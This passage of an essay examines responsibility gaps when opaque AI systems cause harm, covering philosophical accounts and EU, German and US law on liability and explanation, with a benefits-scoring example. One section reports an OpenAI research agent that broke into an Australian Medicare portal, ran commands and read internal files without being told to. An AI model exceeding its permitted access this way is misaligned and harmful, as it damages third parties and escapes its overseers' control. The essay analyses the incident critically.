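Jiang and Naumov hold the developer responsible in a different way. If the developer had corrected the flaw, any wrong refusal would have been the agency's responsibility. By leaving the flaw in, the developer made it possible for the man to be refused without anyone being responsible, and is therefore responsible for that gap. They call this second-order responsibility. Similarly, if a conference paper goes unreviewed because the chair never assigned it to anyone, the chair is responsible for the lack of a responsible reviewer. They prove that if n agents each act once in order, someone is always responsible at some level from 1 to n. At the third level, though, a person is responsible for the fact that nobody is responsible for the gap, which would probably give a claimant little satisfaction.

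### Giving the caseworker a veto

Suppose the agency now lets the caseworker stop any refusal. She acts last, so she can always guarantee that the man gets his award. By the strict definition, she is responsible for every wrong refusal that goes out. The agency has closed the responsibility gap by adding a line to the manual, and in the third row of the table she is now the only person responsible.

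However, she knows only the score, and she can't stop every refusal, because the office must also avoid paying people who aren't entitled. If γ requires the right decision in both kinds of case, her position looks like this.

| | The man is entitled | The man is not entitled |
|---|---|---|
| She lets the refusal stand | Wrong | Right |
| She stops it | Right | Wrong |

In each column, one of her actions leads to the right decision. But she can't tell which column she is in, because the score is 0.31 in both, and neither action is right in both. She can get the decision right only in the sense that anyone can open a combination safe, because some series of turns will open it. If responsibility requires having had an action that one could have known would work, she isn't responsible, and there is a responsibility gap again.

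The formal results also change when people lack information. In *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (2025), Jiang and Naumov report earlier work by Naumov and Tao on procedures where people act in several steps. With full information, these procedures avoid responsibility gaps only if there is always some point at which one person can settle the outcome either way. When information is incomplete, avoiding gaps also depends on what that person knows.

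The caseworker could escape her position by reading the file. Buddeberg (2026) argues in *Shared Responsibility for the Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* that a human reviewer needs to understand the proposed decision and have the ability and time to weigh the relevant moral and legal considerations. An agency that gives the caseworker a veto but withholds the file and allows her only four minutes per claim could have made her properly responsible and chose not to. In Jiang and Naumov's terms, the agency bears something like second-order responsibility for the gap.

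Buddeberg adds that if nobody understands how a system reached its conclusion, the reviewer cannot justify that conclusion and can at best explain why people chose to use the system. Giving the reviewer a veto without the means to use it well is therefore not the suitable arrangement that premise (4) requires.

### Whether there is a gap, and whether it is new

Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci distinguish four responsibility gaps. At the benefits office, nobody may be to blame for the man losing his flat (a culpability gap). The caseworker may be less able to understand and explain what she and her colleagues are doing (a moral accountability gap). The public may be unable to get reasons from officials (a public accountability gap), and the engineers may not realise how their own work affects what the model does to claimants (an active responsibility gap). Mecacci and Lotte van Elteren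 have since added a fifth gap, vulnerability, according to *Beyond Responsibility* (2026), a workshop programme from the German university FAU. They argue that people who share control with a machine often misjudge how much control they have, and so accept too much or too little responsibility.

Da Silva objects that these four problems have different causes and that solving one may not solve the others. If the office switched to an explainable model, the public would get reasons, but there might still be nobody to blame. This is a good reason not to treat the four as a single problem, though Santoni de Sio and Mecacci could agree with that. The list would still help the man work out which of his complaints an explanation would settle.

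Danaher has described a further mismatch, a retribution gap. When a robot kills someone, people look for a guilty party to punish, but the robot is not a suitable target and its makers may not be guilty. One can reply that an unsatisfied wish to punish is not in itself an injustice. People whose homes burn down after a lightning strike may also wish there were someone to punish. The wish can still do harm if it leads people to punish someone who doesn't deserve it.

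Daniel Tigard denies that technology creates a responsibility gap. He argues that blame is only one of several practices involved in responsibility. Where nobody is a fair target for blame, people can still demand reasons from those involved. For some machines this may be enough. With an opaque model, however, the reasons are missing too, so the manager can explain why she bought it but not why it refused the man.

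Peter Königs asks those who worry about responsibility gaps to say exactly when they arise and why they would be so bad. The model's 550 wrong refusals suggest that a gap can arise when everyone has taken reasonable care and the machine still makes a mistake that would have been careless in a person. Such a gap may be bad because, as Baum and colleagues point out, a person who can be blamed has a motive to be careful. But this reason applies mainly to people who could have done better, and they are to blame anyway. Königs is therefore right that a gap left after everyone has taken proper care is less alarming than it first sounds.

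Huzeyfe Demirtas (2025) argues that responsibility gaps exist but are not new, cannot be avoided and do no moral harm that would count against using AI. There is plenty of evidence that they are not new. Da Silva retells a case from Philip Pettit in which a three-member committee will impose a pay cut to fund safety measures only if a majority agrees on each of three questions. Each member answers no to a different question, so all three oppose the cut. But each question passes by two votes to one, and the cut goes ahead. The employees may feel wronged, yet every member can point to a "no" vote as evidence of having opposed the result. Pettit also discusses a ferry that sank in the English Channel in 1987, drowning nearly 200 people. The inquiry found that the company was extremely sloppy, but the courts could not identify any individual who was seriously enough at fault.

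Opaque AI can still worsen the familiar problem of working out who is responsible. After a shipwreck, investigators can question everyone and piece together how the accident happened. At the benefits office, every witness might give a full and honest account without investigators learning why the man was refused. One model can also repeat a mistake across 50,000 claims before anyone notices.

Llorca Albareda (2025), in *Uncovering the gap*, argues that the supposed AI gap reduces to one of two older problems, depending on how one understands AI's agency. One is the *problem of many hands*, in which so many people contribute to an outcome that it is hard to tell who is responsible. The other is whether a group can be responsible as a group. Both problems arise in the benefits office, where a contractor, a data firm, a manager and a caseworker all played a part. The office might be to blame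 for a bad procedure even if none of its employees is.

But opacity can raise a problem about responsibility even when only one person is involved. A doctor might train a model on her own patients' records, test it carefully and use it alone. If it misleads her in a way she could not have anticipated, there is nobody to share the responsibility with and no group to take it over. One may conclude that she took a reasonable risk and is not to blame, but that conclusion does not depend on how many people were involved.

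### Taking responsibility without fault

Some philosophers think people can close a responsibility gap by choosing to take responsibility. Maximilian Kiener argues that, just as a patient can make an operation permissible by consenting to it, someone can make themselves answerable for harm an AI system has caused by saying they will answer for it, even after the harm has happened. Doing so does not make them guilty of anything. Trystan Goetze argues that the professionals who build such systems are so closely connected to what the systems do that they ought to take responsibility for it, much as parents apologise when their child breaks a neighbour's window.

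Lang and colleagues propose that clinicians, hospitals, programmers and the companies that employ them each take some responsibility for an opaque system's errors, including errors they are not to blame for. They draw on Shlomo Cohen's idea of "forced supererogation", where someone must either do more than duty requires or do something wrong but blameless.

The obvious weakness is that people may not volunteer to take responsibility. A contractor facing a thousand angry claimants has good reason to express regret and do nothing more. *Closing the Responsibility Gap* (Gong, 2025) proposes a rule that doesn't depend on volunteers, under which responsibility should go mainly to people who intentionally and voluntarily did something that put the situation beyond control, and who expected to benefit personally. Gong holds that every gap involves at least one such person. The contractor fits this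 description, but someone who builds a free model for a charity, hoping only to help claimants, mostly doesn't. The people wronged by that model need an answer just as much.

Taking responsibility also cannot supply missing knowledge. If the manager tells the man that she will answer for the refusal, she still can't tell him why his claim scored 0.31. She can apologise, tell him how the office tested the model and why she thought it good enough, and have someone read his file and decide the claim again. That would matter a great deal to many people in his position, although it isn't the explanation he asked for.

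### Relief and vulnerability

Danaher's later view, that a responsibility gap can be a welcome relief, is strongest for choices with no right answer, such as who gets the only ventilator. Most decisions to refuse benefits do have a right answer, and the man's complaint is that the office got it wrong. The relief would also go to people other than those who suffer the harm. *No One to Blame* cites research on organisations that present AI as objective and free of human influence to shield themselves from consequences. An organisation that benefits from a gap has little reason to try to close it.

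Shannon Vallor and Tillmann Vierkant (2024) think the whole debate has concentrated on the wrong conditions for responsibility, control and knowledge. Psychology suggests that people often have little control over their behaviour and poor knowledge of its causes, yet others still hold them responsible. On the view Vallor and Vierkant favour, the best justification for this is that it helps people become better at acting responsibly. They think the real responsibility gap comes from an imbalance of vulnerability between people and AI systems. The claimant can lose his home because of what the model does, but nothing he says or does in return can hurt the model.

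This explains why complaining to a machine is so unsatisfying. But people have always faced such an imbalance when dealing with powerful institutions, and a caseworker with a secure job may also have nothing to fear from the man she refuses. Even though the model is not vulnerable, the people and companies behind it can be, since a manager can lose her job and a contractor its contract. Which of them it would be fair to dismiss still depends partly on what they controlled and knew.

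### The agent that broke into a Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a website of Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, the country's public health insurance. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the agent's task was to research medical spending. It was an internal agent without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. Early on 19 June, Australian time, it tried and failed to get non-public data from another government body, then hacked into the Medicare statistics portal.

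The agent had found a way to run commands on the portal's server without a password. It read parts of internal program files and created a small test file. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent had accessed patients' records or other personal information. Nobody is reported to have ordered the break-in. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's Kwon Apologizes to Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026) quotes Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, as telling a parliamentary committee that the company's models had accessed government websites "in ways they were not directed to".

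On Matthias's reasoning this looks like a gap, because nobody chose the target or the method, and the agent's makers may not have foreseen either. The *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI-driven cyber incident*, from the prime minister's department (PM&C), also says that the behaviour of advanced AI is difficult to predict and control, and that even the companies developing it do not yet know the extent of the risks.

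The caseworker couldn't avoid wrong refusals by stopping every refusal, because some of the claimants really were ineligible. But OpenAI could have prevented the break-in by confining the AI agent to copies of web pages or to a list of approved sites, without knowing which website it would attack or how. This would probably have made the research slower or less realistic, but it would have worked whatever Services Australia did. By Jiang and Naumov's strict definition, OpenAI is therefore responsible, if a company counts as a single agent.

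The knowledge condition needs more argument. OpenAI gave its public models safeguards that this agent lacked, which suggests it knew agents could misbehave without them. The company later found the incident in a review of billions of training and evaluation runs. If only one run in a hundred million led to a break-in, two billion runs would produce about 20. As with the 50,000 claims, the total may be almost certain even if each event is impossible to foresee. PM&C describes such incidents as "warnings months ago". If those warnings came before June, OpenAI has even less excuse.

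Services Australia could also have kept the agent out by fixing the flaw in its portal, but it apparently didn't know about the flaw until OpenAI reported it. The problem of many hands may still arise within OpenAI, where individuals might have fair excuses even if the company has none. For example, the person who set the research task may have assumed that someone else had restricted the agent's access, and an engineer who knew about the missing safeguards may have had no say over which tasks the agent received.

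Opacity had little to do with how OpenAI disclosed the break-in. Its security team had documented the break-in by 12 August, but the company did not tell Services Australia until 10 September, 29 days later. It did so by emailing an inbox meant for tips from the public, where staff did not look at the message for about a day and a half. People at OpenAI knew what had happened and could have told the Australian government at any time. PM&C found the timing and method of disclosure inadequate, and *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that OpenAI conceded it had handled the incident badly.

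Kwon's apology resembles taking responsibility as Kiener describes it, except that OpenAI does seem to have been at fault. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI wrote that it meant to "take accountability" partly by helping to work out how developers and governments should identify and disclose such incidents. This is useful, but accountability in Bovens's sense also requires a forum that can question the company, as the parliamentary committee could, and impose consequences.

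Consequences were less certain. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that in November Anthony Albanese, the prime minister, did not directly answer when asked whether OpenAI had avoided criminal charges because it had not technically broken the law. Tony Burke, the minister for cybersecurity, said nobody should be able to argue that they "didn't know the computer was loaded". The review recommended considering a new offence for companies that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent harmful conduct by their AI models. A prosecutor would then have to show what the company failed to do, but would not have to find anyone who ordered the break-in.

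## How the law assigns responsibility for opaque outputs

The man with the spinal condition can consult a lawyer without settling whether anybody is to blame for the refusal of his claim. He could seek three things, and could get one without the other two. To get his arrears, he has to convince a tribunal that he qualifies for the benefit. To get compensation for the flat he lost, he has to find someone who is liable. To learn why his claim scored 0.31, he has to find someone with a legal duty to tell him.

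### Why courts can decide without a culprit

A judge has to rule for one side, whereas a philosopher may conclude that nobody knows enough to say who is responsible. The burden of proof lets the judge rule even when nobody knows what happened. In most civil cases the person who sues has to prove his case and loses if he can't. Lawmakers can also shift the burden, so that the defendant loses unless it can show that it did nothing wrong.

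Courts also apply an external standard of care. In *Vaughan v Menlove* (1837), a man stacked his hay so badly that people warned him it might catch fire, and he said he would chance it. The hay caught fire and the blaze destroyed his neighbour's cottages. He argued that he had honestly used his best judgement, but the English court held him to the standard of a prudent man. A manager who never thought of comparing her model's error rates could be liable on the same basis, whether or not she deserves moral blame.

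Liability can also serve purposes other than blame, such as compensating a victim or making whoever profits from a risk pay for the harm.

### Proving negligence

Someone who sues for negligence normally has to show that the defendant had a duty to take care and breached it, and that the breach caused a foreseeable kind of harm.

The man's case might fail for lack of a duty of care, whether or not AI was involved. In *Jones v Department of Employment* (1989), the English Court of Appeal held that an official who refused a claimant unemployment benefit owed him no duty of care, because he could appeal the refusal. English courts are also reluctant to award damages in negligence for financial loss without injury or property damage. Some other legal systems are more generous to people who sue the state.

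If a court did accept a duty, he would have to show a breach. In an American case of 1947 about a barge that broke loose, Judge Learned Hand suggested that leaving out a precaution is careless if

B < P × L,

where B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of harm without it, and L is the size of the loss. The manager could have sent the 3,000 claims from people whose conditions vary to her caseworkers, which would have prevented 270 wrong refusals a year. If reading a file costs £40 and a wrong refusal costs the claimant £5,000, she saved £120,000 and caused £1.35 million of expected losses. English courts weigh the same factors less formally.

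This calculation doesn't require anyone to explain the model, but the man needs the error rates for people like him. If the office or its contractor has them, a court can order their disclosure and experts can interpret them. Chesterman points out that the law has long dealt with secrecy and complexity in these ways.

Opacity makes causation harder to prove. The man must show that he would probably have received the benefit if the manager had taken care. The model wrongly refuses 450 of the 3,000, and caseworkers would wrongly refuse 180. Even if all 180 were among the 450, the other 270 would have received the benefit, so his chance of getting it was at least 60%. That might be enough where the test is "more likely than not", although judges are often wary of deciding an individual case from group figures.

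He would find it harder to sue the contractor for training the model on old decisions that were too harsh on back pain. He would need to show that a model trained on better records would have scored him at 0.5 or more. An expert could correct the records, retrain the model and score his claim again, but this could cost more than his arrears.

Foreseeability is less of an obstacle to liability than Matthias's argument implies. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), a boy knocked a paraffin lamp into a manhole and was burned in the explosion that followed. The defendants were liable because burns from an unguarded lamp were foreseeable, even though the explosion was not. Wrong refusals by an AI system are foreseeable in the same way, even when nobody could have predicted how the system would reach a particular one.

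Courts can also infer carelessness from an accident itself when other evidence is missing. In *Byrne v Boadle* (1863), a barrel of flour fell out of a warehouse onto a man in the street, who did not know how it happened. The judges inferred carelessness because barrels don't normally fall out of warehouses if people look after them. The same inference works for an AI system that does something absurd, but it works badly for a model with a known error rate of 2%, because such a model makes mistakes even when everyone has been careful.

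### A chatbot's promise

*Vicarious liability* makes an employer pay for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer was careful. But it applies only if an employee committed a wrong. If the caseworker reasonably relied on the score, she did nothing wrong, and the model is not an employee. A legislature could extend the rule to models, but their opacity would again hide which mistakes would have been careless if a person had made them.

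Air Canada tried to avoid responsibility for its chatbot's advice by relying on the fact that a chatbot is not an employee. In 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on the airline's website about bereavement fares. It replied that he could buy a ticket and apply for the reduction within 90 days. The airline then refused him the reduction because its actual policy required him to apply before travelling. When he took the case to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions.

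In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued, in effect, that its chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal called this a remarkable submission. It held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot's answers accurate. Moffatt won about 650 Canadian dollars in damages, plus interest and fees.

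The tribunal did not need to know why the chatbot gave that answer, because Moffatt had a screenshot that anyone could compare with the airline's policy. A score of 0.31 is harder to prove wrong, because someone first has to work out whether the man qualifies. The tribunal also based its decision on the airline's own carelessness, so a company that had tested its chatbot thoroughly might have had a better defence, although customers could still argue that they had relied on a promise.

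### Liability for defective software

Under *product liability*, the manufacturer of a defective product pays for the harm it causes, even if the manufacturer was not careless. EU countries have had such a rule since the 1980s, but it was unclear whether software counted as a product. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) makes clear that software is a product. Member states must adopt the new rules by 9 December 2026, and the rules cover products that reach the market or enter service on or after that date. Free and open-source software is exempt if nobody develops or supplies it commercially.

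The victim still has to prove that the product was defective, that he suffered damage, and that the defect caused it. EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2022)495*, which reproduces the directive's opening paragraphs, explains that technical complexity had made such evidence hard to gather. The directive therefore obliges a manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence once the victim has made a plausible case, and a court can require the manufacturer to present it in an understandable form. The directive also sets out when courts are to presume facts that the victim cannot prove.

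| What the court has before it | What it presumes |
|---|---|
| The manufacturer fails to disclose relevant evidence | A defect |
| The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm | A defect |
| An obvious malfunction caused the harm during normal use | A defect |
| The product is defective and the harm is typical of that defect | That the defect caused the harm |
| Despite disclosure, proof is excessively difficult, but a defect or causal link is likely | Whichever the victim could not prove |

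Suppose the AI system that reported a malignant tumour as benign reached the EU market in January 2027, and the children of the patient who died sue its manufacturer. They show the court the scan and the later diagnosis, and the court orders the manufacturer to hand over its test results. If the manufacturer refuses, the court presumes a defect. If it complies and the experts still can't say why the system misread the scan, the children can rely on the presumption in the last row of the table. The manufacturer may then rebut that presumption, for example by showing that the tumour was invisible on the scan.

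The missed tumour alone does not prove the children's case, because a product is defective only if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect. Every diagnostic system misses some tumours, as every radiologist does. An unusually high failure rate might help them, however. Mondaq's *Defective by design* describes a 2015 ruling in which the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) held that a pacemaker from a group with such a rate could be classed as defective without proof that the particular device was faulty. If the AI system misses 15% of tumours like the patient's and similar products miss 3%, her children could make a similar argument.

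The last presumption also helps the children less than it appears to, because they must still show that a defect or a causal link is likely. Having to show only likelihood helps a good deal in Germany, where a judge normally has to be convinced of a fact, but it may help much less in Ireland, where showing that something is more likely than not is usually enough.

The manufacturer can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, unless national law removes this defence. Opacity alone shouldn't establish this defence, since testing can reveal that a model fails on certain tumours. Even if the radiologist also made a mistake, the manufacturer is still liable to the children for the full amount, though it can try to recover a share from others who are liable.

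These rules would do little for the benefits claimant, even if the contractor had delivered its model a year later. They cover death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and loss of data, but not financial loss that does not result from one of these. If the refusal had made him clinically depressed, he could claim for the illness and the resulting losses, but he would have to persuade a court that a benefits model can be unsafe.

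Another proposal, the AI Liability Directive of 2022, would have helped people who sue for negligence. A claimant would have had to show that the defendant breached a duty of care, that the breach probably influenced the system's output, and that the output caused the damage. The court would then have presumed that the breach caused the output, which is hard to prove when the system is opaque. The European Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Negligence claims therefore still depend on each country's rules.

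### Reasons from public authorities

Compensation doesn't answer the man's question. Public law can come closer to answering it, because many authorities have to give reasons for their decisions. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court held that officials must give people a hearing before stopping their welfare payments, and that whoever decides should state the reasons and the evidence. EU institutions have a general duty to give reasons, and many national authorities have similar duties. Judges can use these reasons to check whether an authority applied the right rule and considered the relevant facts.

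*Bukla (C-26/25)* (Matevžič, 2026) describes a Hungarian practice that resembles that of the benefits office. When the security services consider a foreigner a threat, their opinion binds the immigration authority. Because the information is classified, neither the foreigner nor the authority learns the reasons. Judges may see the file, but that doesn't enable the foreigner to dispute it. Matevžič, whose organisation has fought the practice for seven years, argues that it breaches EU law and presents *Bukla* as the latest CJEU ruling to reinforce the right to know. In an earlier case, the CJEU had held that a person must in any event learn the essence of the grounds.

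A caseworker whose manual makes the score binding is in much the same position as the Hungarian official. But the security services have reasons, and a court can order them to disclose at least the essence of those reasons. If a court orders the contractor to disclose everything it has, the man will receive several million weights rather than reasons.

American judges were more tolerant of secrecy in *State v. Loomis* (2016). Eric Loomis, who had been sentenced to six years in prison, argued that he could not challenge his COMPAS risk score because its calculation was a trade secret. The Wisconsin Supreme Court replied that he could check the information used to calculate it, which came from his own answers and public records. He could therefore have corrected a wrong date, but he could not have argued that the program gave his age too much weight.

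The court also held that judges may not use such scores to decide whether to send someone to prison or for how long. According to Chesterman, it required that scores in future cases come with a written warning about the program's proprietary nature and the limits of its accuracy. A warning may make judges more careful, but it does not help them tell whether a particular score is wrong. The court also upheld the sentence because other factors supported it, which left room for a judge to be swayed by the score and justify the sentence on other grounds, like the judge who tossed a coin.

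### When a score is itself the decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. Regulators can enforce the rule with large fines. Duman (2026), in *Uber's €825 Million GDPR Fine*, reports that Uber had deactivated drivers' accounts automatically, without human review.

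The word "solely" seems to let an organisation avoid the rule by having a person give final approval. SCHUFA, Germany's best-known credit agency, argued similarly in the CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), often called the *SCHUFA* case. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. When she asked how SCHUFA had calculated her score, it described its methods in broad terms but kept the factors and their weights secret. It added that it only supplied information, and that lenders made the decisions.

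The German court that referred the SCHUFA case to the CJEU had found that banks refused a loan in almost all cases where the score was too low. The CJEU held that if a lender "draws strongly" on a score, calculating that score is itself an automated decision. Otherwise nobody would have to explain the score, since SCHUFA could say that it had not made the decision, and the lender generally wouldn't know how the score was calculated.

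A refused customer rarely knows how much the lender relied on the score, and German courts disagreed about what she had to show. In January, the appeal court OLG Bamberg held in *Keine Ansprüche gegen Auskunftei aufgrund der automatischen Erstellung eines Score-Werts* (2026) that producing or passing on a score is not enough, and that the automated decision must take legal effect directly, without anyone else exercising their own judgement in between. The VwGH (2026), Austria's supreme administrative court, held that it is enough if the automated result plays a decisive role in a decision about the person.

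Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled on four such cases on 21 October 2026. Pfitzer (2026) explains in *Auskunft zum SCHUFA-Score* that a customer now has to show only that a company received her score and made an unfavourable decision at around the same time. The court will then presume that the score was decisive unless SCHUFA casts doubt on this. SCHUFA can't do so just by pointing out that banks have a legal duty to assess borrowers themselves, because that duty doesn't show how much weight the score carries in practice. Hesse (2026) observes in *SCHUFA vor Gericht* that outsiders could hardly ever have proved this.

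The court sent all four cases back to Dresden without ordering SCHUFA to explain the scores. It did so because the Dresden court had failed to consider whether the scores had harmed anyone. Hubrig (2026), in *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut*, criticises the rulings for granting transparency only after harm has occurred. Someone who wants to know, before applying for a loan, why her score is low may have to wait until she is refused one.

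### What an explanation must contain

Where Article 22 applies, people can also demand "meaningful information about the logic involved" under Article 15. In the CJEU case *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a phone company had refused a woman a contract for 10 euros a month because the credit assessor Dun & Bradstreet rated her too great a risk. The information she received suggested that her credit was very good, so even if it sounded plausible, it can't have faithfully explained her score.

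The CJEU held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data, so that she could contest the result. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step would do, because she couldn't understand either. The judges suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. MLex's *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says* (2025) reports that if Dun & Bradstreet believes the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must turn to an authority or court, which weighs both sides' interests.

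The benefits office could give this kind of explanation without being able to interpret its model. It could tell the man what the statistician found by changing his answer about stairs and deleting his part-time job. He could understand this, and it would draw his attention to the job, which he had already left. But it would not show whether the model was right to count his answer about stairs as it did.

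The German judges asked for somewhat more. Pfitzer reports that in one of their cases, SCHUFA's estimates of the probability that a man would pay ranged from 2.13% to 22.43% for enquiries from the same bank. SCHUFA had sent him tables that rated each type of data on a scale from "++" to "–". The court held that if he was entitled to an explanation, SCHUFA must explain how it arrived at these ratings and weighted them against each other, and must address obvious puzzles such as why his scores differed so widely.

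However, the judges found that the GDPR gives people no right to learn how scientifically sound a score is. A German borrower may demand an explanation of how the scoring works but not evidence that it is reliable, which is almost the reverse of what Durán and Jongsma would recommend.

### Rules in force and rules postponed

The EU's AI Act of 2024 sets the most detailed duties for an office like this one. It classes AI systems as high-risk if they assess eligibility for public benefits, evaluate creditworthiness or select job applicants. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' limits, interpret their outputs and override them. Article 26 requires the office to assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

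Article 86 gives people a right to a clear explanation of the system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. It covers decisions made "on the basis of" a high-risk system's output, so the office would still owe an explanation even if the caseworker approved each refusal. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed most of them.

| Rule | Position in early December 2026 |
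|---|---|
| GDPR rights concerning automated decisions | In force since 2018 |
| AI Act: bans on certain uses of AI | In force since February 2025 |
| AI Act: oversight and record-keeping for benefits, credit and hiring systems | Postponed to December 2027 |
| AI Act: the same duties for AI in products such as medical devices | Postponed to August 2028 |
| AI Act: right to an explanation | Not itself postponed, but it depends on the postponed definition of high-risk systems |
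| New product liability rules | Cover products that reach the market after 8 December 2026 |
| AI Liability Directive | Withdrawn |

For now, the GDPR is the main source of a right to an explanation. The limit of that right to "solely" automated decisions matters more because Article 86 of the AI Act is not yet fully usable.

### Duties without evidence

The organisation that owes an explanation of an AI-assisted decision may not have one. Piernot and Jankov (2026), in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?*, describe such a decision as the product of a chain of models, data sources, software and people, often under the control of different organisations. A company may keep a record of what it sent to an AI service and what came back, but often has no record of the model's version, the documents the system retrieved or the thresholds that shaped the result. The provider may also have since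 replaced the model, so rerunning the case might give a different answer.

Courts have partly addressed this problem by deciding who bears the duty. The CJEU put it on the credit agency because the lender lacked the information, and under the German presumption the borrower does not have to prove what happened inside a bank. Neither solution helps when nobody kept the evidence, and the European Union's product liability rules have the same weakness. A manufacturer must disclose evidence "at the defendant's disposal", but if it never recorded which version it was running, it may have nothing to disclose, and the first presumption may not apply. The AI Act will require logs for high-risk systems, but that duty starts a year or more after the new liability rules. Until then, an office would be wise to require such records in its contracts.

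If even the engineers can't explain a model, better records would not help, but the law can still make the model expensive or unlawful to use. Blasek (2025) notes that SCHUFA's older scores for particular industries used more than 250 criteria, over 100 of them partly hard to explain, and concludes that SCHUFA needed to change its approach substantially. SCHUFA has since been replacing its old model, though Blasek also notes that the company says its transparency efforts began in 2022, before the CJEU's ruling.

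Another objection is that liability without fault pays victims but gives them no reasons. A manufacturer can settle with the patient's children, admit nothing and keep selling the system. *Beyond the algorithm* (Agyei, 2026) distinguishes legal liability from professional accountability, institutional governance and regulatory oversight, and finds an "accountability vacuum" in medical AI even though laws exist. Hospitals and developers often haven't agreed who should monitor or correct a system, and paying a family doesn't resolve this.

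Still, liability can produce explanations indirectly. Once a court has presumed a defect, the manufacturer can win only by showing what really happened, so it has a strong motive to build a system whose errors it can investigate. The presumption is arguably fair even to a careful manufacturer that can't explain an error, because it chose to sell an opaque product that the patient didn't choose to test, and it can insure itself and spread the cost over its customers.

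### What the claimant could obtain

Suppose the benefits office is in an EU country. The man's best option is an ordinary appeal. A tribunal can read the physiotherapist's diary, decide for itself whether the man can walk fifty metres on most days, and award his arrears. It doesn't have to explain the score or find anyone at fault.

He can also ask the office for the data it holds about him. He would find that it still lists the job he had left months earlier, and could have the entry corrected. He has these rights whether or not the decision was automated.

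To get an explanation of the score, he would argue that the score was the decision. The office treats everything under 0.5 as ineligible, which is at least as rigid as the banks' practice in *SCHUFA*. The office could reply that a caseworker refused him and that *SCHUFA* concerned a score that one organisation passed to another. The Austrian court's wording favours him because it requires only that the score play a decisive role. If he won, the office would have to explain what was actually applied to his data, perhaps using the statistician's results.

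He may have an even better argument. Under Article 22, nobody may base an automated decision on health data without the person's explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest and contains suitable safeguards. A disability claim consists largely of health data. Unless he gave explicit consent or such a law covers the model, the office should not have decided his claim this way, however accurate the model is.

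Compensation for the loss of the flat is less certain. A negligence claim may fail for lack of a duty of care, and the product liability rules don't cover his loss. The GDPR allows compensation for damage caused by a breach, including distress. The LG Bayreuth (2025), a German regional court, ordered a credit agency to pay a woman 3,000 euros. That precedent is weak, because the LG Bayreuth is a court of first instance and its appeals go to the Bamberg court that took the strict view in January 2026. The man would also have to show that the unlawful decision, rather than other debts, caused him to lose his home.

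The caseworker is unlikely to have to pay the claimant anything, since these duties fall on the office. But his lawyer may well want her as a witness. If she testifies that she saw the score of 0.31, looked at nothing else and sent the standard letter, her testimony will be the best available evidence that the score decided his claim.

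## When a person's sign-off carries responsibility

The office could also use the caseworker's testimony against her. Its manual describes the score as advice, she could have awarded the claim, and she signed the letter without opening the file. On paper, the decision was hers. According to premise (4), a person can still answer for a decision like this if the office makes suitable arrangements. A signature alone is not enough, and may only give the office someone to blame.

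### The moral crumple zone

Engineers design the front of a car to crumple in a crash, absorbing the force to protect the driver. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Madeleine Elish (2019) argues that a person who works with a highly automated system can end up protecting the technology in a similar way, even if nobody intends it. When the system fails, the blame falls on whoever was nearest the controls, even if they had little control over what happened, and the technology's reputation is preserved.

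One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 while flying from Brazil to France, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, so the autopilot disconnected and the flight computer stopped protecting the plane against a stall. To recover from a stall, a pilot has to lower the nose, but one of the two junior pilots raised it. The other tried to take over, and neither could feel how the other was moving the controls. The nose then rose so far that the computer treated the reading as invalid and stopped the stall warning. Whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the warning started again. The plane hit the water four minutes and twenty seconds after the sensors froze.

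American news reports focused on the pilots' mistakes. Airbus knew that these sensors could ice up and had begun replacing them, though not yet on this plane. The junior pilots had spent most of their flying hours monitoring automated systems, which gave them little practice at flying by hand. Elish also points out that an autopilot meets certification standards as long as it gives the pilot a specified time to take over, so if the handover goes wrong, the pilot is the only part of the system that can officially have failed.

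The pilots made a mistake, and Elish accepts that they had enough information to avoid it. The caseworker was worse off, because she had only the score and no time to read the file.

### How people use advice from AI

Experiments give little support to the defence the office might offer, that her approval was still a safeguard because a person can catch some of the model's mistakes. In 2023 Max Schemmer and colleagues asked people to decide whether hotel reviews were genuine. As Buijsman describes the study, participants gave their own answer, saw the answer of an AI system that was right 86% of the time, and could then change theirs. They earned extra money for each correct answer. People without the AI were right 55.5% of the time, and people with it 53.9%.

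Buijsman's explanation, that participants kept their own answer in 72% of disagreements, can't be the whole explanation. If they had accepted the AI's answer in a random 28% of disagreements, their accuracy should have risen by 0.28 × (86 − 55.5), or about 8.5 percentage points. So they must have started out less accurate than the other group, or tended to change their minds at the wrong times.

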